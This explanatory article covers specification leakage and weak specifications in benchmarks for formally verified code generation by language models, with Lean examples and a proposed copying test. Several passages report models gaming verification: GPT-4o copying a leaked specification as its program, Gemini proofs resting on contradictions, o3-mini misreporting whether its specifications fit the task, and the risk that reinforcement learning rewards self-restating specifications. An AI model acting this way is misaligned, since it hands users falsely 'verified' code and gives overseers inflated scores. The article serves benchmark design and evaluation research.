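# Preventing specification leakage in benchmarks for verified code generation by language models

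## What specification leakage is

Formal verification means writing a machine-checked proof that a program meets a precise mathematical description of its task. Tests can reveal bugs but cannot rule them out, whereas an accepted proof covers every permitted input. Verification is laborious. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of more than 20 person-years for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Language models might reduce this labour because they can write both the program and its proof, and researchers have built several benchmarks to measure how well they do so.

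These benchmarks depend on the description, called a specification. Specification leakage occurs when the specification supplied with a benchmark already contains the program, so a model can copy it and prove it correct with almost no effort. A related failure occurs when the model writes the specification itself and merely repeats its own code. In both cases the proof is sound and the checker works correctly, but the pass means much less than it appears to.

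### A small function, its specification and its proof

Take a function that returns the largest number in a list of integers. Its specification has two parts. The precondition limits the inputs that the program accepts: here, the list must not be empty. The postcondition limits the output: the result must occur in the list, and no element of the list may exceed it. The implementation is the executable program. The proof establishes that, for every input allowed by the precondition, the program's output satisfies the postcondition. In the language Lean the whole task looks like this:

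```lean
def largest (xs : List Int) : Int :=
  xs.foldl max xs.head!

def pre (xs : List Int) : Prop := xs ≠ []

def post (xs : List Int) (r : Int) : Prop :=
  r ∈ xs ∧ ∀ y ∈ xs, y ≤ r

theorem largest_correct (xs : List Int) (h : pre xs) :
    post xs (largest xs) := by sorry
```

The implementation starts with the first element (`head!`), goes through the list and keeps the larger of the current value and the next element. In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. A benchmark typically gives the model a file with such gaps to fill.

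The postcondition gives no method for finding the largest number. A program could walk through the list as above, or sort it and take the last element, and either would satisfy the postcondition. A specification like this, which states properties of the output but not the steps to produce it, is declarative. The solver still has to think of a method and show that it works.

### How Dafny, Verus and Lean check proofs

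Dafny is a programming language designed for verification, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. In both, the programmer writes preconditions after the word `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`. According to *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the tool translates the program and its conditions into logical formulas that, if they all hold, imply the program is correct. It passes these formulas to an automatic solver, usually an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver such as Z3, and reports whether the solver proved them.

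The solver often needs hints. A loop usually needs an invariant, a statement that holds before the loop and after every pass through it. For a loop that finds the largest number in a list, a suitable invariant is that the current candidate occurs in the list and is at least as large as every element visited so far. Once the loop has visited the whole list, the invariant implies the postcondition. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even with good hints the solver may run forever or return "unknown", because no procedure can settle every formula of this kind.

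Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The author or the model supplies the proof, usually as a script of commands called tactics, each of which transforms the statement still to be proved, and Lean checks the result. A proof for `largest` would probably use induction on the list. Some tactics automate arithmetic or simplification, but whoever writes the script has to work out most of the proof. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) chose Lean for *VERINA* partly because its intermediate steps are visible, unlike those of an SMT solver, so a model can see where an attempt went wrong.

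Lean is still hard despite that visibility. Zhao and colleagues set the same problems in all three languages, and Gemini-3 Flash solved 40.3% of them in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. A shortcut past the proof would therefore help a model a great deal in Lean.

Dafny and Verus support ghost code, meaning definitions that exist only for specification and proof and that the running program cannot call. For example, Zhao and colleagues specify the longest increasing subsequence of a list with a postcondition that uses a ghost predicate. The predicate holds when a series of positions picks out increasing values.

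Lean instead separates values from statements by type. A `Bool` is a true-or-false value that a program computes. A `Prop`, short for proposition, is a statement that someone may prove, and it can cover infinitely many cases, which no program could check one by one. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes Velvet, a verifier for imperative programs built inside Lean, in which specifications are propositions and need not be executable. A specification written as a `Prop` can still contain executable code, though. The same paper's example specifies a primality test using ordinary Lean functions that filter lists.

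### The main benchmarks

Which failure can occur depends on what the benchmark leaves to the model. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest of the five benchmarks below and uses "vericoding" to mean producing verified code from a given formal specification.

| Benchmark | Authors | Language | Size | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | Thakur and colleagues | Lean | 161 problems | specification, code, proofs |
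| VERINA | Ye and colleagues | Lean | 189 tasks | specification, code, proof, singly or combined |
| Vericoding benchmark | Bursuc and colleagues | Dafny, Verus, Lean | 12,504 specifications | code, proof |
| VerifyThisBench | Deng and colleagues | seven tools, among them Dafny and Verus | 154 tasks | specification, code, proof, all at once |
| AlgoVeri | Zhao and colleagues | Dafny, Verus, Lean | 77 problems | code, proof |

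### When the reference specification contains the code

The reference specification is the one that the benchmark's authors wrote or approved, and against which they judge a model's work. Suppose an author had written the postcondition for `largest` this way:

```lean
def leaky_post (xs : List Int) (r : Int) : Prop :=
  r = xs.foldl max xs.head!
```

This specification correctly describes the answer, since for every non-empty list it allows only the largest element. But the expression to the right of the equals sign is also a program. A model can paste it into the body of `largest` and replace the proof by induction with one word, `rfl`, which tells Lean that the two sides are equal by definition. The model doesn't need to recognise that the expression finds a maximum, and it could do as well if every name in the file were meaningless.

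Bursuc and colleagues observe that specifications in existing benchmarks sometimes directly repeat an implementation of the algorithm. They list leakage among the ways a model can cheat, along with switching off the proof checker and rewriting the postcondition. They also treat leakage as a matter of degree, because they think nearly every specification reveals at least the general idea of an implementation. In their view, models will naturally use this information, and authors are responsible for writing good specifications. Ye and colleagues explicitly accepted that responsibility and wrote VERINA's reference specifications so that a model could not use them directly as solutions.

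Leakage inflates a score by an unknown amount, because a copied answer earns the same mark as one the model worked out and the number of leaked tasks is unknown. *WybeCoder* (2026), a paper on verified imperative code, cautions that unless researchers control for leakage, readers of published results cannot tell how far a high score reflects progress in writing code. Leakage can also distort comparisons between languages. If the Lean version of a task leaks and the Dafny version does not, Lean will look easier than it is.

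The copied program is still correct if the reference is, so running it would do no harm. Leakage makes the benchmark's measurement unreliable but, unlike the next failure, it doesn't make the software incorrect.

### When the model restates its own code

Where the benchmark asks the model for a specification too, the result is a generated specification. Suppose the model makes a common slip and starts the running maximum at zero:

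```lean
def largest (xs : List Int) : Int :=
  xs.foldl max 0

def generated_post (xs : List Int) (r : Int) : Prop :=
  r = xs.foldl max 0
```

For the list −3, −7, this program returns 0, which is not in the list. This list is a counterexample to the original postcondition, so no proof can show that the program satisfies it. The generated postcondition can be proved immediately with `rfl`. Lean's verification is correct, but it establishes only that the program returns what it returns. The generated postcondition is a self-restating specification. It repeats the model's code, so the code satisfies it whether or not the code does what the user asked.

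If the model had started from the first element, the restated specification would also have been right, so its form alone does not prove that anything is wrong. But the specification is not independent of the code, and a specification can expose a bug only if its content comes from somewhere other than the buggy code.

A benchmark that counts every accepted proof as a success gives full marks to a faulty program whose specification restates its code. VerifyThisBench has this weakness because the model writes the specification, the code and the proof, and passes if the verification tool returns no errors. Deng and colleagues therefore also asked each model whether its specification matched the problem. On average, the models answered yes for only 43% of their own passing solutions. Although this figure relies on self-assessment, Deng and colleagues inspected some of the solutions by hand and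 found most models honest, with o3-mini the exception. The remaining solutions include every kind of mismatch between specification and task, so the share of passes whose specification restates the code may be far smaller.

Benchmark designers can guard against leakage by withholding a reference specification and requiring the model to prove that its own specification is equivalent, as Thakur and colleagues do. Outside a benchmark, there is often no reference specification.

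Training by reinforcement learning is one such setting. A model produces many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more frequent. If the score is the verifier's verdict, a buggy program whose specification restates its code scores as high as a correct program whose specification states the intended behaviour, and its proof takes far less effort. Training on that score would tend to favour restatement, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

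Tests of existing models give some support to this worry. In Dafny, Gemini-3 Flash produced solutions that the verifier accepted for 55.8% of Zhao and colleagues' problems, but only 40.3% also passed a second check by a language model. Some of the rejected solutions assumed a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, and others implemented a simpler algorithm than the one requested. The comparison is imperfect because a simpler algorithm can still be correct. These models also had to meet fixed specifications, while a model that writes its own specification has one more way to avoid doing the task.

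The other setting is ordinary use, where a person describes a program in plain words and receives code labelled "verified". In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python for this setting, where no human-written specification exists to correct the model's reading of the request. They describe two ways an accepted proof can mislead. The generated specification may omit a behaviour that the user wanted, or it may exclude valid inputs and so make the proof artificially easy. The faulty `largest` illustrates the second, because if a precondition says that the list contains no negative numbers, the program satisfies even the original postcondition.

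A specification that restates the code is harder to spot than an incomplete one because it defines an output for every input, even though some of those outputs are wrong. Users could read the specification before trusting the "verified" label, but they would then be reviewing a copy of the code, which verification was supposed to make unnecessary.

Qian and colleagues count a problem as solved only if the code verifies and the specification covers a list of requirements that people wrote beforehand and hid from the model. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) likewise combines a passing proof with a comparison of the specification against the original request.

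### Specifications that are merely too weak

A weak specification leaves out part of the task, so it accepts wrong answers. For example, if the postcondition for `largest` required only that the result occur in the list, a program that always returned the first element would pass. A specification can be weak even if it contains no code to copy and was written independently of the model's program.

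The best-known example comes from FVAPPS, a Lean benchmark from *Proving the Coding Interview* (Dougherty and Mehta, 2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated its 4,715 files from programming puzzles, turning them into functions to write and theorems to prove. In sample 23, the program must return the smallest sum of money that wins every vote in an election. Each voter has a price and a threshold, and will join either for that price or for free once the number of other supporters reaches the threshold.

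Four theorems serve as the specification for this task. The answer must be at least zero, which is true of any natural number. It must not exceed the total of all the prices. If every voter's threshold is zero, the answer must be zero. It must also be zero for a single voter with threshold zero and price five.

None of the four requires the answer to be above zero. In an appendix, Thakur and colleagues replace the program with the constant 0 and prove the theorems in a few lines. The upper bound, for instance, follows from the library fact that zero is at most any natural number. But zero is wrong if every threshold is at least one and every price is positive, because somebody has to be bought first.

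An honest attempt at the same sample took far more work. Dougherty and Mehta had a person spend ten hours on it, writing the function and showing that it terminates, but the person proved none of the theorems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also failed to prove the upper bound in 100 rounds. Dougherty and Mehta's quality checks could not have removed the problem. The strictest one discards only theorems that look false when tested against a working solution, and every theorem in sample 23 is true of a correct program as well as a useless one.

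Weak specifications also occur outside FVAPPS. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions to their own benchmark and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak. The rate across all tasks may be lower, since weak specifications are easier to satisfy and therefore overrepresented among successes. The team reports FVAPPS results separately because its specifications allow more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of FVAPPS tasks and 17.9% of the other Lean tasks, but this gap is only suggestive because the two sets differ in more than the strength of their specifications.

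Fixing a weak specification by writing out how to compute the answer introduces a leak. A task from the vericoding benchmark, reprinted by Zhao and colleagues, illustrates both errors. The task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence of an array. In Dafny and Verus, the postcondition requires only a number between zero and the array's length, so a program that returns 0 satisfies it. The Lean version builds every subsequence, keeps the increasing ones, and requires the result to be the greatest of their lengths. This captures the task in full, but it is also most of a brute-force program.

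## How to test whether a specification gives away the code

The Lean specification of the longest increasing subsequence shows why leakage is hard to judge by eye. It contains most of a program, but no line sets the result equal to an expression. A reviewer can judge leakage more reliably by using whatever is in the specification as the program and seeing how much proof is left to write.

Anyone can test a public benchmark for leakage. Ye and colleagues' VERINA repository has a folder for each task with a Lean file containing the reference code and specification, so a reviewer only has to replace the code and run Lean again. There seems to be no standard protocol for this test, but the definition of leakage suggests three steps.

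### The copying test

1. Isolate the result. The reviewer checks whether the postcondition has the form `result = e`, where `e` mentions only the inputs, or whether some rearranging brings it into that form. Two inequalities that squeeze the result from both sides amount to an equation.
2. Paste `e` into the body of the program. Lean must accept it as executable code. If `e` depends on something Lean cannot compute, such as a check over infinitely many numbers, the attempt fails here.
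3. Attempt the proof with almost nothing. The reviewer allows only the unfolding of definitions, reflexivity (`rfl`) and Lean's routine simplifier, `simp`, and rules out induction and new lemmas.

If the proof closes, the specification leaks, because a model could have obtained both the program and the proof without understanding the task. If it doesn't, the goals Lean leaves open show how much work remains.

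An example in *P3* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the last step rules out induction and new lemmas. One of the paper's programs for the `largest` task folds `max` over the list, as `largest` does. Before proving the declarative postcondition, the prover has to think of a more general statement, about a fold that starts from an arbitrary number, and prove it by induction. Nothing in the specification corresponds to that arbitrary number. Under the leaky postcondition, `rfl` alone proves the same program correct.

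Some specifications give away the program but not the proof. VERINA's task basic_43, which *WybeCoder* reprints, asks for the sum of the fourth powers of the first n odd numbers. Its postcondition is

15 × result = n(2n + 1)(7 + 24n³ − 12n² − 14n).

Dividing the right-hand side by 15 yields a program without a loop. But division of natural numbers in Lean discards the remainder, so the program is correct only if 15 divides the right-hand side exactly for every n, and neither `rfl` nor `simp` will prove that. (In the printed solution, GPT-5 wrote a loop instead, and one algebraic identity in its proof took 82 lines.) A reviewer should therefore record separately whether the specification gives away the program and whether it gives away the proof.

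The usual quality checks on specifications don't detect leakage. Ye and colleagues tested each reference specification on correct outputs and on deliberately altered ones. A specification that contains a correct program passes this test because it accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one. It also passes two of the three checks behind Lean4Commit0, a benchmark that Li and colleagues built from 108 open-source libraries. Those two checks test whether the specification agrees with the original code and whether it rejects altered versions of that code. In the third check, a language model flags trivial or irrelevant specifications. This might catch some leaks, but a leaked specification can be both relevant and nontrivial.

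### A specification that leaks: counting numbers below a threshold

VERINA's task basic_57, CountLessThan, asks how many numbers in an array lie below a threshold. *WybeCoder* prints it as its example of specification leakage. In ordinary Lean notation, with the name c for an expression that the original writes out twice, the postcondition amounts to:

```lean
def post (numbers : Array Int) (threshold : Int) (result : Nat) : Prop :=
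  let c : Nat := numbers.foldl (fun k x => if x < threshold then k + 1 else k) 0
  result - c = 0 ∧ c - result = 0
```

The expression beginning with `numbers.foldl` starts a counter at zero, goes through the array, and adds one for each number below the threshold.

One of the two conditions on the last line looks redundant, but subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The condition result − c = 0 therefore means only that the result is at most c, and c − result = 0 means that it is at least c. Together they amount to result = c. The reviewer can now paste the expression in as the program:

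```lean
def countLessThan (numbers : Array Int) (threshold : Int) : Nat :=
  numbers.foldl (fun k x => if x < threshold then k + 1 else k) 0

theorem copied (numbers : Array Int) (threshold : Int) :
    post numbers threshold (countLessThan numbers threshold) := by
  simp [post, countLessThan]
```

After unfolding, both conditions become c − c = 0. The simplifier can prove this from the library fact that any number minus itself is zero, although `rfl` alone cannot, because Lean cannot carry out the subtraction for an unknown array. The task therefore fails the copying test.

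*WybeCoder* prints a program from one of its experiments in which a model used the same shortcut. The program assigns the fold expression to a variable and returns it, which requires no understanding of what the expression counts.

A specification can also give away the code through a helper function. In VERINA's basic_45, the task is to return the product of the first even and the first odd number in a list. The postcondition calls a helper that finds the positions of these two numbers, then requires the result to equal their product. The reference program calls the same helper and multiplies the same two numbers. A reviewer who read only the postcondition would see a short equation and might miss that the helper does all the searching.

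### A specification that passes: removing an array element

Ye and colleagues introduce VERINA with a task called removeElement, which deletes the element at position k from an array. The precondition requires k to be a valid position. The postcondition is:

```lean
def removeElement_post (s : Array Int) (k : Nat) (res : Array Int) : Prop :=
  res.size = s.size - 1 ∧
  (∀ i, i < k → res[i]! = s[i]!) ∧
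  (∀ i, i < res.size → i ≥ k → res[i]! = s[i + 1]!)
```

The specification requires the result to be one element shorter than the input. Elements before position k must keep their positions, and later elements must move one position to the left. The reference program is a single library call, `s.eraseIdx! k`, which does not appear in the specification.

The copying test stops at its first step because no equation has `res` alone on one side. The equations concern the size and individual elements of `res`. A model has to either recognise that they describe a deletion and find the library function, or write its own program. In both cases, it then has to prove all the conditions.

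The conditions still determine the output completely. For the array 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and k = 2, they allow only 1, 2, 4, 5. Allowing only one answer is not a sign of leakage, because any adequate specification of this task has to do so.

Still, removeElement passes by a smaller margin than the absence of `eraseIdx!` suggests. Each element of the result has its own equation, so a model can build the array position by position, putting `s[i]!` at position i if i is less than k and `s[i + 1]!` otherwise. Lean's library function `Array.ofFn` builds arrays from such a rule. The proof would need library facts about the size and elements of the new array, plus a case split on whether i is less than k, which is more than unfolding definitions but probably not much more. However, Ye and colleagues chose this task because it was easy to present, and they note that VERINA contains harder ones.

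### Shortcuts that leave nothing to copy

A specification can pass the copying test and still give away a program, either because it defines a relation that translates into recursive code or because a program can use it to check guesses. The argument for checking for these shortcuts is based on analysis of how Lean works, not on experiments.

An author could restate the counting task as a relation between a list and a number, defined by rules:

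```lean
inductive Counts (t : Int) : List Int → Nat → Prop
  | nil : Counts t [] 0
  | below (x xs c) : x < t → Counts t xs c → Counts t (x :: xs) (c + 1)
  | other (x xs c) : ¬ x < t → Counts t xs c → Counts t (x :: xs) c
```

The empty list has count 0. If `xs` has count c, then adding an element x at the front gives count c + 1 when x is below the threshold t, and c otherwise. There is no equation for the result and nothing to paste, but each rule translates directly into a line or branch of a program:

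```lean
def count (t : Int) : List Int → Nat
  | [] => 0
  | x :: xs => if x < t then count t xs + 1 else count t xs
```

The proof uses induction, which the copying test doesn't allow, but it takes no ingenuity because each case applies the rule that the corresponding branch of the program came from. *WybeCoder* makes the same objection to CLEVER's specification of the Fibonacci numbers.

A reviewer can detect whether a relation gives away the code by checking three conditions for every rule: its premises concern only smaller inputs, it builds its output explicitly from the outputs in those premises, and a program can determine which rule applies. If every rule meets all three, a model can transcribe the relation into code. A rule that relates a list to any sorted rearrangement of itself would not meet these conditions, because it doesn't specify how to find the rearrangement.

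The other shortcut is brute-force search. In Lean, a proposition is decidable if there is a procedure for determining whether it is true. If the postcondition is decidable, a program can try possible outputs in turn and return the first that satisfies it. The postcondition of removeElement is decidable on any given arrays because it concerns finitely many positions. Ye and colleagues rely on this when they use Lean to evaluate the postcondition on test cases.

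For removeElement, the search could try every array of the right length whose elements come from the input. With five elements there are at most 5⁴ = 625 such arrays, and with twenty there can be more than 10²⁴. Part of the proof is easy, because anything the search returns has already passed the check. But the model must also prove that the search always finds something, which means showing that an acceptable output exists for every permitted input. The obvious way to show this is to construct the array with the element removed, which is the original task, so this kind of search usually moves the work from the program to the proof.

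Copying from a specification saves real work when the specification lists the candidate answers. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, a post about the company's theorem prover Aristotle, reprints a VERINA specification for the length of the longest increasing subsequence. The specification lists the lengths of all increasing subsequences and requires the result to be the largest, as the vericoding benchmark's does. A program can copy the list and return its largest entry. Proving that an answer exists is also easy, because the empty subsequence always counts as increasing, so the list is never empty, and every non-empty list of numbers has a largest entry.

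That program would be too slow on long inputs, because a list of 40 numbers has more than a trillion subsequences. Lean's proof covers correctness and termination but not speed. A time limit would expose the problem. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of competitive-programming tasks for Verus, accepts generated code only if it passes the tests within a one-second limit.

Some tools can translate a Verus specification from ghost code into executable code. *VeriContest* uses one called Post2Exe to turn a model's postcondition into a Rust program that checks correct and incorrect outputs. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes two macros supplied with Verus that compile specification code into executable code. One of them also generates a proof that the two versions are equivalent, though the verifier does not always accept it. Both benchmarks use the translated specifications for grading, but a model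 with access to such a tool could use the result to build a brute-force search program. A reviewer should therefore check which tools the model may use before ruling out brute force in Verus.

### How common leakage is in VERINA

Ye and colleagues claim that a model cannot use any of VERINA's reference specifications directly, but *WybeCoder* says leakage is common in the benchmark. The basic_57 task refutes the first claim, at least in its natural reading, and basic_45 is another counterexample. These two tasks don't establish that leakage is common, and *WybeCoder* prints one example without giving a number for how often it occurs.

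The two teams may partly mean different things. A postcondition in Lean is a proposition, so the whole of it can't be the body of a function that returns a number. In that literal sense, no VERINA specification is directly usable as code, although an expression inside it may be. Ye and colleagues don't explain what they mean by "directly". They had at least two people review every task, but they don't describe a mechanical test of pasting part of a specification into the program.

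The disagreement affects one of VERINA's findings. Models wrote correct code more often when they received the reference specification along with the description in words. Ye and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to the models' understanding of the specification, arguing that the specification could not serve as code. If many entries leak, some of that improvement may be copying. Repeating the comparison without the leaking entries would show how much of the improvement comes from understanding.

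Nobody appears to have published a count of leaking entries for VERINA or any other benchmark. The closest work is an audit of CLEVER, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026). It ran three AI agent systems on all 161 tasks and found 80 reference specifications arguably erroneous, and CLEVER's authors accepted all of these findings. But these specifications misstate the task, whereas a specification that gives away the code usually states the task correctly.

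*WybeCoder*'s results don't show how many VERINA specifications leak code either. Its success rate on the benchmark fell once it required genuinely imperative programs, but the drop also includes programs that wrapped library functions without copying anything from the specification. In its experiments, models proved that 12 of the specifications are unsatisfiable, meaning that some permitted input has no acceptable output. A specification of the form `result = e` always has an acceptable output, so those 12 cannot leak in this way, which leaves 177 to check.

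### Harmonic's 96.8% score

In December 2025 Harmonic announced that Aristotle had scored 96.8% on VERINA. *WybeCoder* cautions about uncontrolled leakage in response to this score and adds that its authors could not examine the results.

According to Harmonic's own post, the score counts both proofs and disproofs as resolved tasks. Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 tasks (84.7%) and disproved 23. In a disproof, Aristotle shows that the supplied program violates its specification. One such task asks for the k most frequent numbers in a list, and Aristotle found that the program and the specification disagree on the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 with k = 2, where 4 and 1 are equally frequent. Harmonic blames the specification's treatment of ties.

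Harmonic ran Aristotle on VERINA with the reference implementations filled in, so Aristotle wrote no code and had no opportunity to copy any. The company's announcement on the Lean community's chat forum, *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025), likewise describes the test as covering the verification part of the benchmark. *WybeCoder* is right that the score does not demonstrate progress in code synthesis, but this would be true even if no specification leaked.

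Leakage could still have made some of the proofs easier. In basic_45 the reference program and the specification perform the same computation, so the proof needs little more than a case split. If the reference program uses a different method from the expression in the specification, the prover has to show that the two agree, and the leak helps much less. For example, a proof about a fast program for the longest increasing subsequence would still have to connect the program to the list of all subsequences. Harmonic reports a proof for that task and another for an in-place selection sort, but does not say how many proofs were this hard.

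Some outside evidence suggests that Aristotle is a capable prover. In a preliminary study, Sosso and colleagues compared provers on CLEVER and VERINA, supplying the specifications and programs and using only entries verified as correct. Agents based on Claude Code did best, with Aristotle close behind, and specialised models that write a whole proof at once did much worse. Leakage is still a concern, since correct entries can leak.

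Harmonic does not appear to have responded to the caution in *WybeCoder*. The archived forum thread contains no discussion of leakage, but the archive dates from February 2026, before the April version of *WybeCoder*. An outsider could measure how much of Aristotle's score depends on leaked specifications by applying the copying test to VERINA's reference specifications and rerunning Aristotle on the entries that pass. VERINA's files are public, and Harmonic offers the same version of Aristotle through its API.

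## How to write Lean specifications that cannot be copied into code

The copying test finds a leak after the specification is written, whereas Thakur and colleagues tried to prevent leaks while writing the specifications for CLEVER. The benchmark's 161 problems come from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises that OpenAI published in 2021. The team wrote each Lean specification by hand so that a model could not turn its text into a program. They call such specifications non-computable.

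### What "non-computable" means in CLEVER

Every CLEVER specification is a proposition about a program and an input, and nearly all have the same outer shape:

```lean
def problem_spec (implementation : Nat → Nat) (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  let spec (result : Nat) : Prop := ...   -- the postcondition
  ∃ result, implementation n = result ∧ spec result
```

The last line means that the program returns a result and that the result satisfies the postcondition. Thakur and colleagues label this line "program termination". Lean normally accepts a function only with a proof that it terminates, so in practice the line amounts to applying the postcondition to the program's output.

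A computable specification is an executable function or a decidable predicate, which Lean can evaluate to true or false. A non-computable specification is a proposition that Lean cannot settle by computation alone, for instance because it ranges over infinitely many numbers. (Lean's `noncomputable` keyword is different and marks definitions for which Lean cannot produce executable code.) The rule exists because a model can copy any specification that Lean can run.

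Thakur and colleagues use quantifiers, implications and inductive relations to write such specifications. Problem 49, which asks for the remainder of 2ⁿ divided by p, shows what a quantifier can hide. In Thakur and colleagues' released files the postcondition is:

```lean
0 < p ∧ result < p ∧ (∃ k : Nat, p * k + result = Nat.pow 2 n)
```

This is the schoolbook definition of a remainder, with k as the quotient, and it includes no method for finding k. A model has to recognise the definition, write `2 ^ n % p`, and then supply the quotient and two library facts about division in the proof. The idea is good, but 0 < p should have been a premise. Making it a requirement leaves the task impossible for p = 0, which is one of the faults that Sosso and colleagues list in their audit.

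Implications can hide less than they seem to. One of the worked examples in CLEVER's prompts asks for the absolute value of an integer, and its specification is:

```lean
(result ≥ 0) ∧
(impl (-x) = result) ∧
(result = 0 ↔ x = 0) ∧
(0 ≤ x → impl (-x) + result = 2 * x) ∧
(x ≤ 0 → impl (-x) + result = -2 * x)
```

The specification does not contain the usual definition, "x if x is not negative, otherwise −x", but a reader can derive it. The second line lets the reader replace `impl (-x)` with `result`, which turns the fourth line into 2 × result = 2x and the fifth into 2 × result = −2x. Dividing by two gives the program's two cases, result = x and result = −x. Lean can also evaluate every line for a given program and a given x, so the specification is computable by CLEVER's definition. The specification of problem 53 is similarly disguised, with an addition written as a subtraction.

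### Fibonacci as a relation

Thakur and colleagues explain the inductive style with the Fibonacci numbers 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. Their example of a leaking specification has this postcondition:

```lean
match n with
| 0      => result = 0
| 1      => result = 1
| n' + 2 => result = implementation n' + implementation (n' + 1)
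```

For input 0 the result must be 0, and for input 1 it must be 1. For any other input, written as n' + 2, the result must be the sum of the program's own outputs for the two preceding inputs. A model can turn this specification into a working program by deleting `result =` from each line and replacing `implementation` with the function's own name. The last line's reference to the program would normally prevent this, but a recursive function may call itself. The proof splits into the same three cases, and `rfl` closes each of them.

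An appendix to the CLEVER paper prints another leaking version. For n of at least 2, it requires a list of n + 1 numbers that begins with 0 and 1, in which every later entry is the sum of the two before it, and the result must be the last entry. This describes a loop that fills an array. The specification is also too weak, because its clauses for n = 0, n = 1 and n ≥ 2 are implications joined by "or", where "and" was presumably meant. No number equals both 0 and 1, so at least one of the first two implications has a false premise and is therefore true. A program that always returns 7 would satisfy the specification. Sosso and colleagues found the same mistake in the released specification of problem 161.

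The non-computable version defines a relation between two numbers. In this listing `IsFib` replaces the longer name `fibonacci_non_computable`:

```lean
inductive IsFib : Nat → Nat → Prop
  | base0 : IsFib 0 0
  | base1 : IsFib 1 1
  | step  : ∀ n f₁ f₂,
      IsFib n f₁ → IsFib (n + 1) f₂ → IsFib (n + 2) (f₁ + f₂)
```

`IsFib n f` means that f is the Fibonacci number at position n. The first line declares that `IsFib` takes two numbers and yields a proposition, without designating either number as input or output. The rule `base0` puts 0 at position 0, and `base1` puts 1 at position 1. By `step`, if f₁ is at position n and f₂ is at position n + 1, then their sum is at position n + 2. Because the definition is inductive, a pair belongs to the relation only if these rules produce it. For example, to show that 2 is at position 3, a proof applies `step` to positions 0 and 1, which puts 1 at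 position 2, then again to positions 1 and 2.

The postcondition is now just `IsFib n result`. CLEVER's released files use this relation for problem 55 and define a similar one for problem 46, a Fibonacci variant in which each number is the sum of the previous four.

### Recovering the function from the relation

*WybeCoder* objects that this remedy is incomplete. The relation is the graph of the Fibonacci function, meaning the set of all pairs of an input and its output, and a model can easily get from the graph back to the function. The recovery takes one line per rule:

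```lean
def fib : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 0
  | 1     => 1
  | n + 2 => fib n + fib (n + 1)
```

The rules meet all three conditions for transcribing a relation into code, and transcribing them produces the same program that the leaking specification revealed.

The proof has changed, however. `IsFib n (fib n)` isn't an equation, so `rfl` doesn't apply, and for an unknown n Lean cannot unfold `fib` far enough to reach a base case. The proof needs induction:

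```lean
theorem fib_correct : ∀ n, IsFib n (fib n)
  | 0     => .base0
  | 1     => .base1
  | n + 2 => .step n (fib n) (fib (n + 1))
               (fib_correct n) (fib_correct (n + 1))
```

In the last case, the theorem refers to itself at n and n + 1, and these induction hypotheses supply the two premises that `step` requires. The proof is longer than three uses of `rfl`, but it copies the structure of the relation, as the program did.

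The relation also blocks brute-force search. A program cannot try 0, 1, 2 and so on until one satisfies `IsFib n`, because Lean has no procedure for deciding `IsFib`. Someone could write one, but the obvious way is to compute the Fibonacci number and compare it with the candidate.

For a program that uses a better method, the choice of specification makes little difference. The recovered function is very slow, since it recomputes the same values over and over, and `fib 40` takes more than 300 million calls. A sensible program carries two consecutive Fibonacci numbers along:

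```lean
def go : Nat → Nat → Nat → Nat
  | 0,     a, _ => a
  | k + 1, a, b => go k b (a + b)

def fastFib (n : Nat) : Nat := go n 0 1
```

To verify the `go` implementation against the relation, the prover has to find a statement about arbitrary starting values, namely that if a is at position i and b is at position i + 1, then `go k a b` is at position i + k. Under the leaking specification, the prover needs a different general statement, that `go (k + 2) a b` equals `go k a b + go (k + 1) a b`. Each statement takes one induction on k to prove. The inductive style therefore adds work mainly for the model that copies, as it should, but only a few lines.

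The description of Problem 46 requires an efficient function and forbids recursion. The specification constrains only outputs, so a slow recursive function copied from it still passes.

### Problem 72: how hiding the code weakened the specification

HumanEval's problem 72 asks whether a list q is a palindrome whose sum is at most w. Thakur and colleagues use it as their main demonstration of leakage and its cure. The leaking postcondition is:

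```lean
result ↔ (List.Palindrome q) ∧ (List.sum q ≤ w)
```

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, copied everything to the right of the double arrow and returned it as the program. Its proof has five commands, none of which depends on what a palindrome is. They unfold the specification, name the program's output, offer that output as the required result, and simplify twice.

For the non-computable version, Thakur and colleagues replaced the double arrow with implications:

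```lean
(result → List.Palindrome q) ∧
(result → List.sum q ≤ w) ∧
(¬ List.Palindrome q → ¬ result) ∧
(¬ (List.sum q ≤ w) → ¬ result)
```

The last two lines repeat the first two. "If the list is not a palindrome, the result is not true" is the contrapositive of "if the result is true, the list is a palindrome", and the two are logically equivalent. So the whole specification means only that a true result implies both conditions. Nothing requires the result to be true when both conditions hold, and a program that ignores its input can pass:

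```lean
def implementation (q : List Int) (w : Int) : Bool := false

theorem correctness (q : List Int) (w : Int) :
    problem_spec implementation q w := by
  simp [problem_spec, implementation]
```

A false result satisfies the first two implications because their premises are false, and the last two because their conclusions are true. But the right answer for the list [3] with a limit of 5 is true.

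Sosso and colleagues report that the fault in problem 72 is in the released reference as well as the paper, so a program that always returns false satisfies the specification. They found the opposite fault in problem 110, where a program can always answer "YES". Problem 72 is also one of only four entries that Thakur and colleagues released with a complete correctness proof. That proof could not have revealed the fault, because a correct program also satisfies a weak specification.

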